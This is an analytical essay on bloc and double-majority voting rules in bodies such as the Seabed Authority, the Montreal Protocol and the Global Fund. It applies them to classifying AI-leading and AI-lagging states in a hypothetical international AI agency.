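The Council's 1996 rules recommend marking ballot papers differently for each chamber so that officials can count each chamber's votes separately. But no vote by chamber is known to have taken place.

The Authority's record-keeping makes this hard to establish with certainty. According to its *Basic Texts* (2012), the Authority keeps sound recordings of its meetings but no verbatim or summary records. It warns that its press releases are not official and may contain mistakes. The official accounts are the presidents' statements after each session and the Secretary-General's annual reports.

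The Council appears to have made its recorded decisions by consensus or something close to it. During the pandemic the Council used a silence procedure, under which a draft passes if nobody objects before a deadline. A list of decisions from the International Seabed Authority (2022) includes one from December 2020 on an exploration plan from Blue Minerals, a Jamaican company.

In July 2026 the Council extended three exploration contracts, as the Commission had recommended, although members had good reason to disagree. One contract belonged to Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority was already investigating whether contractors had broken their obligations, and Greenpeace urged the Council to use the renewal to respond to the parent company's plans to mine outside the Authority. Before the Council extended the contracts, several governments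 said that approval should not affect the inquiry.

On the last day, delegates spent hours in informal talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026) calls the search for consensus protracted. In the final hour, delegates adopted several decisions that they had discussed only behind closed doors.

### The seat waiting for the United States

The 1982 Convention reserved a seat in the consumer group for the largest consumer of seabed metals. The 1994 agreement instead reserved it for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect on 16 November 1994, if that state wanted it. That state was the United States, so the seat remains reserved for it even if another economy becomes larger or consumes more metal.

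The United States has never taken its seat in the consumers' group. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has not approved the Convention, so the country is not a member of the Authority. The Assembly elected Italy to the group in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

As a member, the United States would need the support of two of the other three consumers to block an ordinary decision, but only one to save a recommended plan of work. Its strongest power would be to prevent a consensus on mining regulations or on how to share the proceeds, which any Council member can do regardless of chamber.

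The concessions of 1994 brought in several industrial states. Germany, Italy, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all joined by 1997, but the concessions did not win the US Senate's approval. Since the agreement also dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, it is hard to tell how much the chambers contributed.

The United States has its own law for seabed mining in international waters, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which had been largely dormant. In March 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company announced that it would apply for permits under this law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits.

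The process has since moved forward, but more slowly than some accounts suggest. American officials told the Authority in July 2026 that they had approved no applications, although *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) states that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery of nodules. By late September, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency in charge, had certified the company's exploration application, a step before the licence. Two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had not released the documents the public needed to comment, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

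On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 13 percent that morning. Investors evidently think an American permit would be valuable, even though many members of the Authority consider mining outside its system illegal.

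Developing countries have a direct interest in the outcome of the American applications, which overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority reserves for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The Enterprise is supposed to mine on behalf of all countries. A majority in the developing countries' chamber could block a Council decision to give that area away, but the chamber has no vote on an American permit.

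International law may still limit what the United States can do. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm before mining are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. On this view, bypassing the Authority would put more responsibility on the United States, because it alone would have licensed the mine. The argument does not depend on who owns the nodules, the question most other scholars have asked.

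Mathlouthi suggests that the Council ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. The Assembly discussed such a request in July 2026 but could not reach consensus. If the Council voted on the request, it would need 24 votes at full attendance, and three members of any small chamber could block it. Without approval no request is made, so the chamber voting rule could end up protecting a state that never joined the Authority.

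## Whether the rule matters when decisions are taken by consensus

The Montreal Protocol, the Global Environment Facility (GEF) and the Seabed Authority's Council all have detailed rules for separate or double counts, but none is known to have settled a disagreement that way. Governments still bargained hard over these rules, and the talks on the GEF's rule once collapsed. Their effort would make sense if a voting rule can affect decisions without a vote. Lockwood Payton (2010) argues in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that it can, with states bargaining in "the shadow of the vote".

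### How a vote that never happens can change a decision

Delegates who know the rule can work out who would win a vote. Suppose again that the organisation has ten rich and thirty poor members, and that a decision needs two thirds of the votes. If all thirty poor states and three rich ones support a motion, they have 33 votes and need only 27, so the other seven rich states have little to bargain with. If the organisation also requires a majority of the rich states, the supporters need three more rich votes. They have to change the motion or offer something in return, and further concessions are worthwhile as long as the motion remains better for them than no decision.

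The supporters need only three of the seven states, so they will probably approach the three that ask for the least. The other four may get no concessions, even if they have the most to lose.

Woods (1999) argues in *Good Governance in International Organizations* that the GEF's Council treats a matter as agreed when "an informal tally of would-be votes around the table" shows the majorities that a formal vote would need. This is weaker than the usual consensus, in which no state present objects. A donor with few allies would drop its objection because everyone could see that it would lose a vote.

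Woods relies on officials in international agencies, who say voting structures affect influence throughout their organisations even though formal votes are rare. Woods first made the claim about the GEF in 1998, in a passage that Jakobeit reproduces, and worded it as a statement about how the Council will reach decisions. The account is plausible and comes from someone who had studied these institutions, but it doesn't describe any particular tally or show that one changed a decision.

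Under IMF rules, the chair of the executive board should find the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote. Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, counts only thirty formal votes up to mid-1971, 25 of them between 1946 and 1953. But Woods (2005), in *A note on decision-making reform in the IMF*, reports that voting shares strongly influenced the board's judgement of when it had reached consensus. The G7, a group of seven large rich economies, held just over 45 percent of the votes and needed only one more director to pass an ordinary decision. African countries made up a quarter of the members but had little more than 4 percent of the votes. According to a former South African director, this made it almost impossible for them to put anything on the agenda.

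Woods expected a double majority at the IMF to push the G7 to seek African allies, because counting countries would make African support valuable. The IMF has never adopted a double majority for ordinary decisions, so this prediction is untested.

John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury on the plans for the IMF, wrote to his fellow economist Jacob Viner on 9 June 1943 that "in actual working voting power is not likely to prove important". He added in the letter, which Gianaris quotes, that an organisation that voted about everything would soon break down.

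Voting power matters in the IMF even though, as Keynes predicted, the Fund seldom votes. His negotiating position suggests he knew that it mattered. When the United States proposed high special majorities for many decisions, Keynes vigorously opposed them because they would let the Americans block whatever they disliked and would limit Britain's freedom of action.

Other governments have also fought over votes they rarely cast. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, developed countries became the main donors and demanded more than their original third of the votes. In 1997 the members replaced the three-way split with a system based partly on membership and mostly on contributions. Governments presumably thought the votes mattered, though some may have cared about status or wanted something to show their parliaments.

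Like a bloc vote, the right to leave an organisation can matter even when it isn't used. In 1944 an adviser to the US State Department argued that small countries' ability to withdraw from the IMF "acts as a brake" on how the large ones use their votes. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found exit clauses in 77 percent of founding treaties with weighted voting, compared with 41 percent of those that require unanimity. They also found that these clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. Drafters apparently valued the right to leave without expecting states to use it often, which makes it more believable that they valued unused bloc votes for the same reason.

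### Other explanations for agreement

The Council may reach consensus simply because its members agree. Most GEF members accept that they have to cooperate on global environmental problems, and most of them benefit from the projects. If nearly every Council member supports a project, it will pass under almost any voting rule.

Donors' control over money could also explain much of the consensus. The GEF's Council divides a sum that donors have settled elsewhere. Developing countries could vote to block projects, but this would not raise the total, and the blocked projects would be in developing countries. They therefore have good reason to accept a programme they find disappointing.

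By the time a proposal reaches a meeting, someone has already defined the problem and dropped most of the alternatives. Jakobeit points out that the GEF's Council meets only twice a year, while the World Bank's directors meet continuously and can, at least in theory, influence proposals earlier. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), every member had one vote, but Woods writes that in practice the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada often negotiated among themselves and presented the others with a virtually finished decision.

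Small delegations have trouble even following the business. Woods estimated that one African director's office at the IMF, which represented 24 countries, should have been taking part in about 42 loan review missions, as well as preparing the regular reviews of each country's economy. A state must be present to object to a consensus, but in 1996 only 72 of the WTO's 124 members had a delegation in Geneva.

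The African Development Bank is the best case for the view that a majority of votes is not enough to control an institution. African members held a majority on its board, but Woods found that the non-African minority had in practice set the bank's direction, because it did more of the work of evaluating performance and developing new policies. The board spent its time on the details of individual projects.

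The Inter-American Development Bank is a less clear case. Latin American and Caribbean countries held most of the votes, yet the United States had enormous influence. The American delegation had more resources for research and lobbying, the bank was in Washington, and a quarter of its top managers were American. But the United States also had formal powers, since it could veto constitutional changes and had negotiated a procedure for delaying loans it disliked. It is hard to say how much of its influence came from staff and how much from these powers.

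Both banks show that a majority of votes doesn't enable a group to run an organisation. A double majority gives a bloc the more modest power to stop a proposal. Blocking a proposal takes fewer staff than writing one, but a delegation still has to understand the proposal well enough to know whether to object.

States can also win each other's agreement by offering aid, loans or support on another issue. Lockwood Payton suggests that consensus makes such deals easier, because a government that changes its mind doesn't have to vote publicly for something it had opposed. These deals are compatible with the argument about unused votes, because members of a bloc that can stop a decision can demand more in return for letting it through.

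In other cases the pressure has come from the threat to stay out altogether. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, developing countries had enough votes to impose decisions by simple majority, and the industrial states had too few to block them. But the industrial states refused to negotiate on those terms, and a seabed treaty without them would have been worth much less. The conference therefore agreed to seek consensus first, and to vote on a text only after deciding by a two-thirds majority that all efforts at consensus had failed.

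### How to tell the explanations apart

Consensus decisions are weak evidence of whether a body's voting rule matters. The members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on a rule for voting. They considered draft rules of procedure in 1995, and the next year they agreed to apply all of them except the paragraph on votes. Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG's call for voting at Cancun* reports that developed countries had wanted a double voting system, and that all decisions over the following 16 years were by consensus. Members of the ozone treaty also decide by consensus, although they have a bloc vote to fall back on. Any effect of the bloc vote must therefore be on the content of decisions or on how often members reach them.

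Researchers could look for this effect in an organisation that uses different rules for different matters. In the Seabed Authority's Council, three of the four investors can block a budget, but any one member can block the mining regulations. If delegates bargain according to who could block, an investor without allies should win more changes to the draft regulations than to a budget it dislikes just as much. If influence depends on money or expertise, the richest or best-staffed delegations should do about equally well on both. Where members mostly agree, neither text should change much.

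A change of voting rule would be another test of whether the rule matters, but members tend to change the rule when something else has changed too. At the agricultural fund, the rich countries gained votes after they had become the main donors, so a later shift in the fund's lending could have come from their added votes or from their role as donors.

The effect of the voting rule is hardest to separate from the effect of officials' control over the agenda. If officials expect a bloc to stop a proposal, they may drop it before any delegate sees it. Their control over the agenda would then seem to explain the decision, although the voting rule had caused it. Only early drafts, internal memos or honest interviews could reveal this, and informal consultations usually leave no record.

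Lockwood Payton proposes that when members reach consensus on an issue that had clearly divided them into coalitions, this is a credible sign that states traded votes. But the members might instead have found a good compromise, or the weaker side might have given up because it expected to lose a vote.

The start of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the 1980s is well documented but still ambiguous. Five developing countries and middle powers refused to join a consensus on launching the talks. The United States, the European Community and Japan then agreed to add subjects that the five wanted. Lockwood Payton argues that the three avoided a vote because developing countries would probably have outvoted them. This fits the theory, but the three also needed other countries to take part in the talks and make concessions, which winning a vote could not have achieved.

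### Donors and implementers at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for health programmes in poorer countries, and its board has two blocs of ten seats each. The *donor group* has eight donor seats, one for private companies and one for private foundations. The *implementer group* has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people living with the diseases. The division is close to the usual one between rich and poor, although both blocs include members that are not states.

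Under the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022), the board first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion needs the support of two thirds of those present in each group. When everyone is present, that is seven of the ten votes in each group, so four members of either group can block a motion. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote because the rule counts everyone present.

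Absence works differently because the board can meet with only six members of each group, and four votes on each side are then enough to pass a motion. Eight of the twenty members could therefore in principle pass one. But five members of one group could also prevent the board from doing business by staying away.

The board can also act without a vote, on a "no-objection" basis. An ordinary motion passes unless four members of either group object, while a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of *each* group object. Four donors can therefore stop a grant, but all ten implementers cannot stop a refusal unless four donors also object. Although the two groups have equal voting status, their power is unequal under this procedure because refusals are harder to block than grants.

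The clearest case of this board using its voting procedure is the choice of an executive director. According to a February board paper (Global Fund, 2026), members first rank the finalists in a straw poll, giving five points to their favourite, three to the next and one to the third. Unless a very clear consensus emerges, they repeat the ranking in formal rounds and drop the lowest candidate each time. The last remaining candidate then needs two thirds of each group in a yes-or-no vote.

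In October 2017 the board also agreed that if that vote fails, it will lower the threshold in steps until the candidate wins. The last column of the table assumes that all twenty members vote and that everyone in the other group supports the candidate.

| Stage | Votes needed | Opponents in one group needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | 7 of 10 in each group | 4 |
| First fallback | 14 of 20 overall, with at least 6 in each group | 5 |
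| Second fallback | 14 of 20 overall | 7 |
| Third fallback | 11 of 20 overall | 10 |

Four donors who dislike a candidate can block the first vote, but they know that unless the whole donor group joins them, the candidate's supporters only have to wait for a later vote. The last voting rule, which ignores the groups, may therefore matter most for bargaining. The board evidently decided that having a director was more important than protecting each group through the final vote.

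The Fund reports that the voting procedure worked well when the board chose its director in 2017. But the ballots are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether either group blocked a candidate or whether members changed their votes because they expected the threshold to fall. The board approved the fallback steps in advance so that members would judge them on their merits, before they knew which candidate each step would help.

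Another fund with a similar design, the Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), almost started without group votes. GCERF supports local work against violent extremism. Its framework document allowed decisions by a majority of each of two groups, with donors, companies and foundations in one and implementing countries and non-governmental organisations in the other. In *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), GCERF's secretariat proposed a simple majority of the whole board instead, at least initially, "for the sake of simplicity".

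### Coffee exporters and climate donors

The International Coffee Organization still gives its exporting and importing sides equal votes, as in the old commodity system. Under its 2007 agreement, members seek consensus first. If they fail, a decision needs the support of 70 percent of the members present and voting on each side.

An earlier coffee agreement shows what can happen when neither consensus nor a vote produces a decision. In July 1989 the members could not agree on how to divide export quotas, so they suspended them, and coffee prices fell sharply. Producers of milder coffees, with American support, wanted larger shares, and Brazil did not want to give up its own. Counting their votes separately protected exporters and importers from each other, but the main dispute cut across both groups. The default outcome, a market without quotas, hurt most exporters whichever side they had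 taken.

The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, has a board of twelve members from developed countries and twelve from developing countries. The board started without an agreed voting procedure, so for several years it could decide only by consensus. In July 2018 it spent much of a meeting disputing the agenda and approved no projects, and the executive director resigned.

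A year later the board adopted a fallback vote. It requires a four-fifths majority, and a small number of opponents from either group can also stop a decision. This ends the single member's veto but leaves both groups well protected. It also gives researchers a rare chance to compare the same board with and without a fallback vote, although the fund got a new director and a new round of money in the same year.

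### What the large datasets measure

Comparing many organisations could in theory make up for the shortage of individual votes. Blake and Payton, two political scientists, compiled the voting rules of 266 international organisations. Forethought reports that about 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, while how democratic the founders were made no significant difference.

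This research explains which rules founders choose, so it can't show what the rules do afterwards. Its categories also don't distinguish bloc majorities from other weighted voting. Lockwood Payton's related data from 2010 class the GEF, the jute organisation, the tropical timber organisation and the IMF all as "weighted". Commodity bodies have often counted producers and consumers separately, while the IMF usually pools all votes. A comparison of weighted and unweighted organisations therefore mixes bodies that protect each bloc with bodies that don't.

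The 2010 data give some evidence about which states want consensus. Of 102 organisations with a voting rule other than unanimity, 18 also provided for consensus in their founding texts. At least one major power was a founding member of 14 of those 18 (78 percent), compared with 59 percent of the others. The difference was in the direction Lockwood Payton expected, but the sample was too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

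Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people working at international organisations and found that respondents thought organisations with consensus rules were worse at solving problems. According to Forethought's summary of the results, respondents gave better ratings to regional organisations, to those with independent secretariats and to those where members deliberated more.

The finding is a reason to worry about requiring consensus, but it is weak evidence about bloc majorities. The respondents rated performance by their own impressions. Founders may also have chosen consensus for the problems on which governments disagreed most, which would be hard to solve under any rule. To isolate the effect of a bloc vote, a study would have to compare organisations that all seek consensus but differ in what happens when it fails. The Global Fund would belong in one group and the climate convention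 in the other, and the study would still have to account for health grants being easier to agree on than emissions cuts.

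## Deciding which states belong to which bloc

An organisation must sort its members into blocs before it can count votes by bloc. The Global Environment Facility avoided this by counting every state twice. The Montreal Protocol combines a measured limit with a list that governments negotiated, while the Seabed Authority lets groups of states nominate their own representatives from lists of eligible states.

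### Developing country status and 0.3 kilograms

Under Article 5 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a state has to meet two conditions to delay its obligations and vote in the developing bloc. It must be a developing country, and its annual consumption of CFCs and halons, the first chemicals the treaty controlled, must have been below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at some later time before 1 January 1999.

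The treaty set a precise limit on consumption but did not define a developing country. In May 1989 the parties instead listed the countries they considered developing. The list, in Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989), includes China, India, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies. Three years later, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*, a working group recommended that the parties judge each new application separately rather than adopt criteria.

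A per-person limit allows populous countries to consume more in total. With roughly 1.1 billion people in 1990, China could consume about 330,000 tonnes a year before reaching the limit, while Singapore, with three million, reached it at about 900 tonnes. This is reasonable if the aim is to give poor people a fair share of a useful product, but damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount consumed.

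In 1993 the parties kept South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus out of Article 5 because they consumed too much (*Decision V/4*). All six were on the 1989 list, so governments accepted them as developing countries but would have counted their votes with those of the United States and Japan. In the same decision, the parties moved Malta and Bahrain into the developing bloc based on new data.

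### Growing rich without changing blocs

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Classification of Parties* now lists South Korea, Singapore and the three Gulf states from the 1993 decision in the developing bloc again. They presumably qualified when their consumption fell below the limit. Their wealth does not affect their status, because Article 5 has no income test. The consumption limit no longer separates rich countries from poor ones either, because the parties have phased out the chemicals it measured.

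A country that exceeded the limit after joining the bloc did not automatically lose its place. Under *Decision IV/15*, the parties would consider its situation if it asked them to, and the compliance committee would look for an "amicable solution", possibly with financial help. Article 5 removed one reason to exceed the limit. It based a country's later cuts on its average consumption in 1995–1997, capped at 0.3 kilograms per person, so consuming more than that did not increase its allowance.

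States have also left the developing bloc by choice. The Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions, *Definitions and classification*, includes requests from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia to leave the list. All five joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and the most likely reason for their requests is that members had to follow the EU's stricter rules on these chemicals anyway.

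South Africa was not on the 1989 list of developing countries, but in 1997 the parties accepted it as one, which gave it a vote in the developing bloc. They noted that the UN Development Programme and other environmental treaties already classified it that way. In return, South Africa promised not to resume using chemicals it had phased out, and not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had already made (*Decision IX/27*). The parties had set a similar condition in 1994, when they urged countries that moved into the developing bloc not to seek Fund money for national programmes (*Decision VI/5*).

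Case-by-case decisions have produced some odd groupings. Of the fifteen former Soviet states, only Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Turkmenistan are in the developing bloc, all of which had applied. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are still in the developed bloc with the United States and Germany, although they are much poorer than South Korea and Singapore, which are in the developing bloc.

The parties can also change a state's obligations without moving it to the other bloc. Under the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, a few states in the developed bloc follow a slower schedule. Azerbaijan has asked for clarity on how this schedule applies to it. In July 2026 Canada reminded delegates that the original division had depended on which countries identified themselves at the time rather than on objective criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

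Under the UN climate convention, a state is added to the list of countries with stronger obligations only if it agrees. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* shows that when members added countries including Croatia, Liechtenstein and Monaco, they noted that each had agreed. This protects states from a hostile majority, but it also lets a state that has become rich stay off the list for as long as it likes.

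### Groups that choose their own representatives

At the Seabed Authority, the Assembly first lists the states that qualify for each of the four special-interest groups on the Council: consumers, investors, exporters, and developing states with particular needs. Each group then nominates as many candidates as it has seats. If a group has more qualifying states than seats, the states should normally take turns, and the group decides how. A state that qualifies for several groups can stand for only one and votes only with that group, according to the text on ChanRobles Virtual Law Library.

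China shows why this last restriction is necessary. It imports large amounts of metal, sponsors several seabed contractors and is a developing state with a large population, so it could qualify for three of the groups. It would have one vote in four among the consumers or investors, but one in about 22 in the developing countries' chamber. The rule lets China choose its chamber but prevents it from voting in two at once.

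South Korea can hold an investor seat without anyone deciding whether it is a developing country. Singapore is harder to place. Being an island state is one of the listed special interests, but the special-interest seats are only for developing states, and the voting section of the agreement does not define "developing state".

Criteria also limit a group's power to exclude states it dislikes. The ozone treaty's regional groups, which nominate officials and committee members, have no such criteria. In November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Kyrgyzstan complained that some members of the Eastern European group were trying to push out the five Central Asian states. This was part of the background to that year's dispute over a committee seat, in which the Council of the European Union blamed Russia for blocking the group's nomination.

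The Ozone Secretariat then looked into the group's history. Its *Summary of background information on membership of the group* (2026) explains that the regional groups are informal, decide their own membership and give the secretariat no records of it. The Eastern European group nominated Central Asian officials for meetings of the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, in 2005, 2008 and 2014, and for a meeting of the Protocol's parties in 2015. But the UN's list of the group has 23 members, none from Central Asia.

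When delegates met in Bangkok in July 2026, Russia asked whether anyone could force a state to move to another regional group. The secretariat answered that nobody could, and added that each group determines its own members. Those two principles do not settle what happens when a state wants to stay and the group wants it to leave. Several Eastern European members offered to nominate Central Asian officials if all 23 agreed, but the Central Asian states rejected this as a demotion. The parties settled the matter of the committee seat only after Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy, and they postponed the membership question to their November meeting.

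A state can also vote in a bloc but have no way to get one of the bloc's committee seats. Until 2004 the developing countries of Eastern Europe and Central Asia had no seat on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, because the seven developing-country seats went to other regions. These countries now get one of the seven seats every fourth year.

### Joining a bloc to weaken it

A state could join the other bloc to weaken that bloc's veto, though there is no known case of this in the Montreal Protocol or the Seabed Authority.

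Suppose the organisation with ten rich and thirty poor members passes a motion only with two thirds of all votes and a majority in each bloc. A motion then needs six rich votes. If four poor states that support it move to the rich bloc, that bloc has fourteen members and a majority is eight, so only four of the original ten have to agree. If eleven poor states move, they outnumber the ten rich ones, and the thirty poor states can pass the motion even if every rich state votes no.

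Small chambers are much easier to capture. In a Seabed Council chamber of four, two members who support an ordinary decision can stop the chamber from blocking it.

The Montreal Protocol discourages developing countries from switching blocs. A country that switched would lose its later deadlines and its access to the Multilateral Fund, and the other members would expect it to contribute to the fund. At least 51 developing countries would have to accept these terms to outnumber the 50 voting states already in the other bloc. The Seabed Authority relies more on its criteria to prevent such moves, since a state cannot make itself one of the eight largest investors in seabed mining by declaration.

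Timing rules help too. Under the 1994 decision, a government could correct its consumption data for a past year, but the correction could not change its classification for that year. An AI agency could similarly bar a state from changing blocs while a vote is pending.

### Three measures of AI-leading status

An AI agency would need another way to sort states. It could measure the AI computing power in each country, the strength of the companies there that train AI models, or the production of advanced chips. These measures would give quite different lists.

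The figures now available put different countries first. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent. Neither figure would be a good basis for votes, because a data centre that stores email counts the same as one that trains AI models, and a country can hold many patents without having a leading model.

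The table gives a rough placement in late 2026. "Unclear" means that the answer depends on where the agency sets its threshold.

| State or group | Computing power | Most capable models | Advanced chip production | Montreal Protocol bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading | Leading | Leads in design, less in manufacturing | Developed |
| China | Leading | Close behind | Makes its own, but less advanced | Developing |
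| EU states | Unclear | France has the strongest claim | The Netherlands makes essential machines | Developed |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Depends on how ownership counts | Lagging | Developed |
| Taiwan | Lagging | Lagging | Leading | Neither |
| South Korea | Unclear | Unclear | Leading in memory | Developing |
| Gulf states | Growing | Unclear | Lagging | Developing |
| India | Unclear | Lagging | Lagging | Developing |

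A list based on which states produce the leading models would be the shortest. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and these are some months behind. A strict threshold might therefore leave only the United States and China in the AI-leading bloc. If decisions needed approval from a majority of the bloc, each country would have a veto, because both would have to approve.

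The United Kingdom would have a good claim to be AI-leading if the agency counted where researchers work, but a weak one if it counted who owns the model. This is because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

Computing power raises the same difficulty in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres that depend on American chips and partly serve American companies. The host government can tax, inspect or shut them down, while the US government can restrict the supply of new chips. An agency would have to decide which kind of control should entitle a state to a vote in the leading bloc.

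Ranking states by chip production would put Taiwan and South Korea near the top. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory those chips need. This measure identifies states that could interrupt everyone else's AI development. That ability may deserve its own protection, but the states that have it don't necessarily develop the most capable AI.

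Taiwan also has no seat in most UN bodies. The ozone treaty's classification puts it in neither bloc, and an AI agency open only to UN members would exclude it. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory, which is a precedent for a compromise, but China would have to accept such an arrangement again.

The European Union's members might together have enough computing power to count as leading even if few of them would qualify separately. If the agency measured them together but gave each of the 27 a vote, the leading bloc would have 29 members, including the United States and China. Fifteen EU states could then approve a decision for the whole bloc even if the United States and China both objected. The agency could avoid this by giving the EU a single vote or by measuring each member state separately.

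India is easier to place for now. It would probably start in the lagging bloc because none of its companies trains models close to the strongest, although Okolo and Raji describe it as developing significant AI capabilities. It might later qualify for the other bloc through computing power.

### China on both sides

China counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty and negotiated alongside the Group of 77 over the Global Environment Facility, but it is one of the two leading powers in AI. Okolo and Raji use the term "Global Majority" for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They include China but call it a notable exception to the concentration of AI resources in the West.

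An agency that copied the Montreal Protocol's blocs would give little protection to the two leading powers, the United States and China. The United States would have one vote among fifty in the developed bloc, the same as Monaco, San Marino or the Holy See. Twenty-six states with no leading AI company could approve a decision on that bloc's behalf. China would have one vote among 147 in the developing bloc, which would also include South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states.

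A limit per person would not solve the problem. With 1.4 billion people, China could have far more computing power than the United Arab Emirates and still have less per person. The agency might then put the Emirates in the leading bloc and China in the lagging one. Such a limit would be a sensible way to decide who should receive help getting access to AI, but a poor way to identify the states whose AI development most affects everyone else. The two purposes may need separate lists, so that China could count as developing for financial help and as AI-leading for votes.

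Self-declaration would let China choose its own bloc. China has good reasons to stay with developing countries. It values their support on many other issues, and in a small leading bloc it would vote beside its main rival. But a seat in a small bloc would also give it much more power to block decisions, so the agency could not safely assume which bloc it would choose.

### Revising the list

A fixed threshold for computing power would soon be out of date. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a threshold set at 2 percent of the total would equal only 0.25 percent after three years. Many more states would pass it without getting any closer to the leaders.

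The Seabed Authority's criteria avoid this because they are relative. Consumers qualify by their share of the world total and investors by their rank, so the criteria don't become outdated as the total grows. But the Authority measures consumers' share over five years, which is a long time in AI. A state that built most of its capacity last year might still be below the threshold on a five-year average.

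Yearly revision would probably be enough for a list based on computing power, because large data centres take time to build, but a list based on the best models could change with a single release. To stop states near the threshold from repeatedly switching blocs, the agency could move a state only after it has been on the other side of the threshold for two years in a row, though a new leader would then spend an extra year voting with the lagging states.

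Members have a stake in how states are classified. If a simple majority of all members could revise the list, the larger bloc could add friendly states to the smaller one. If each bloc had to approve every change, either could veto a state's entry or exit and keep the old list in force. It is probably safest for members to agree on a formula before they know which states it will move, and to let a technical body apply it. The Ozone Secretariat had a limited version of this role in the 1990s, when it provisionally classified developing countries whose data were incomplete.

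The formula would still depend on states reporting their data honestly. Under the ozone treaty, a country provisionally classified as developing generally lost that status after two years if it failed to report, so governments that wanted the later deadlines and funding that came with the status had a reason to report. In an AI agency, a state might hide computing power if the leading bloc had to accept more inspections, or exaggerate it if that bloc had more influence. An automatic penalty for not reporting would work only if the agency knew which bloc the state wanted to be in.

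Chip sales would provide a check, since a few companies make most of the advanced chips. But buyers can resell the chips, and China has reason to distrust figures from American companies. For the growing number of chips China makes itself, the other members would have to rely on Chinese records or send inspectors.

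## Whether bloc majorities could protect AI-leading and AI-lagging states from each other

If governments created an agency with the power to restrict AI, both AI-leading and AI-lagging states would have reason to fear being outvoted.

Few states lead in AI, so the other members of an AI agency could outvote them on limits to AI training, inspections of data centres or orders to share technology. The United States was outvoted in the UN General Assembly on 12 October 2026, when a declaration on preparing for pandemics passed by 153 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel also against (allAfrica, 2026). That declaration is not binding, but the agency's decisions could be. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant controls inside AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what could happen if states changed those controls by vote. A hostile majority could slow down the chips that one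 country mainly uses, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology.

Lagging states have to worry about rules that make the leaders' advantage permanent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a worldwide halt to work on AI that far exceeds human abilities. MIRI regards such AI as an extinction risk. The draft agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that some models had already passed, but lets people keep using existing models. A country without a strong model could therefore not train one on the same scale as those that other countries would keep.

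At China's launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### An argument with four premises

The case for giving each side a separate count depends on four premises.

1. AI-leading and AI-lagging states have distinct interests.
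2. A majority of a bloc's members speaks for the bloc.
3. One bloc harms the other through decisions that the agency adopts.
4. States that lose a vote stay in the agency and comply.

If all four were true, a double majority would protect each bloc from the other. None is entirely true of AI, and each leaves different states unprotected where it doesn't hold.

### Twelve leading states and 48 lagging ones

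Suppose an AI agency has 60 members, 12 leading states and 48 lagging ones. A decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each bloc. If every member votes, it needs at least 40 votes, including at least 7 from leading states and 25 from lagging ones.

| | Two thirds only | Two thirds and a majority in each bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Leading votes needed if every lagging state votes yes | None | 7 |
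| Lagging votes needed if every leading state votes yes | 28 | 28 |
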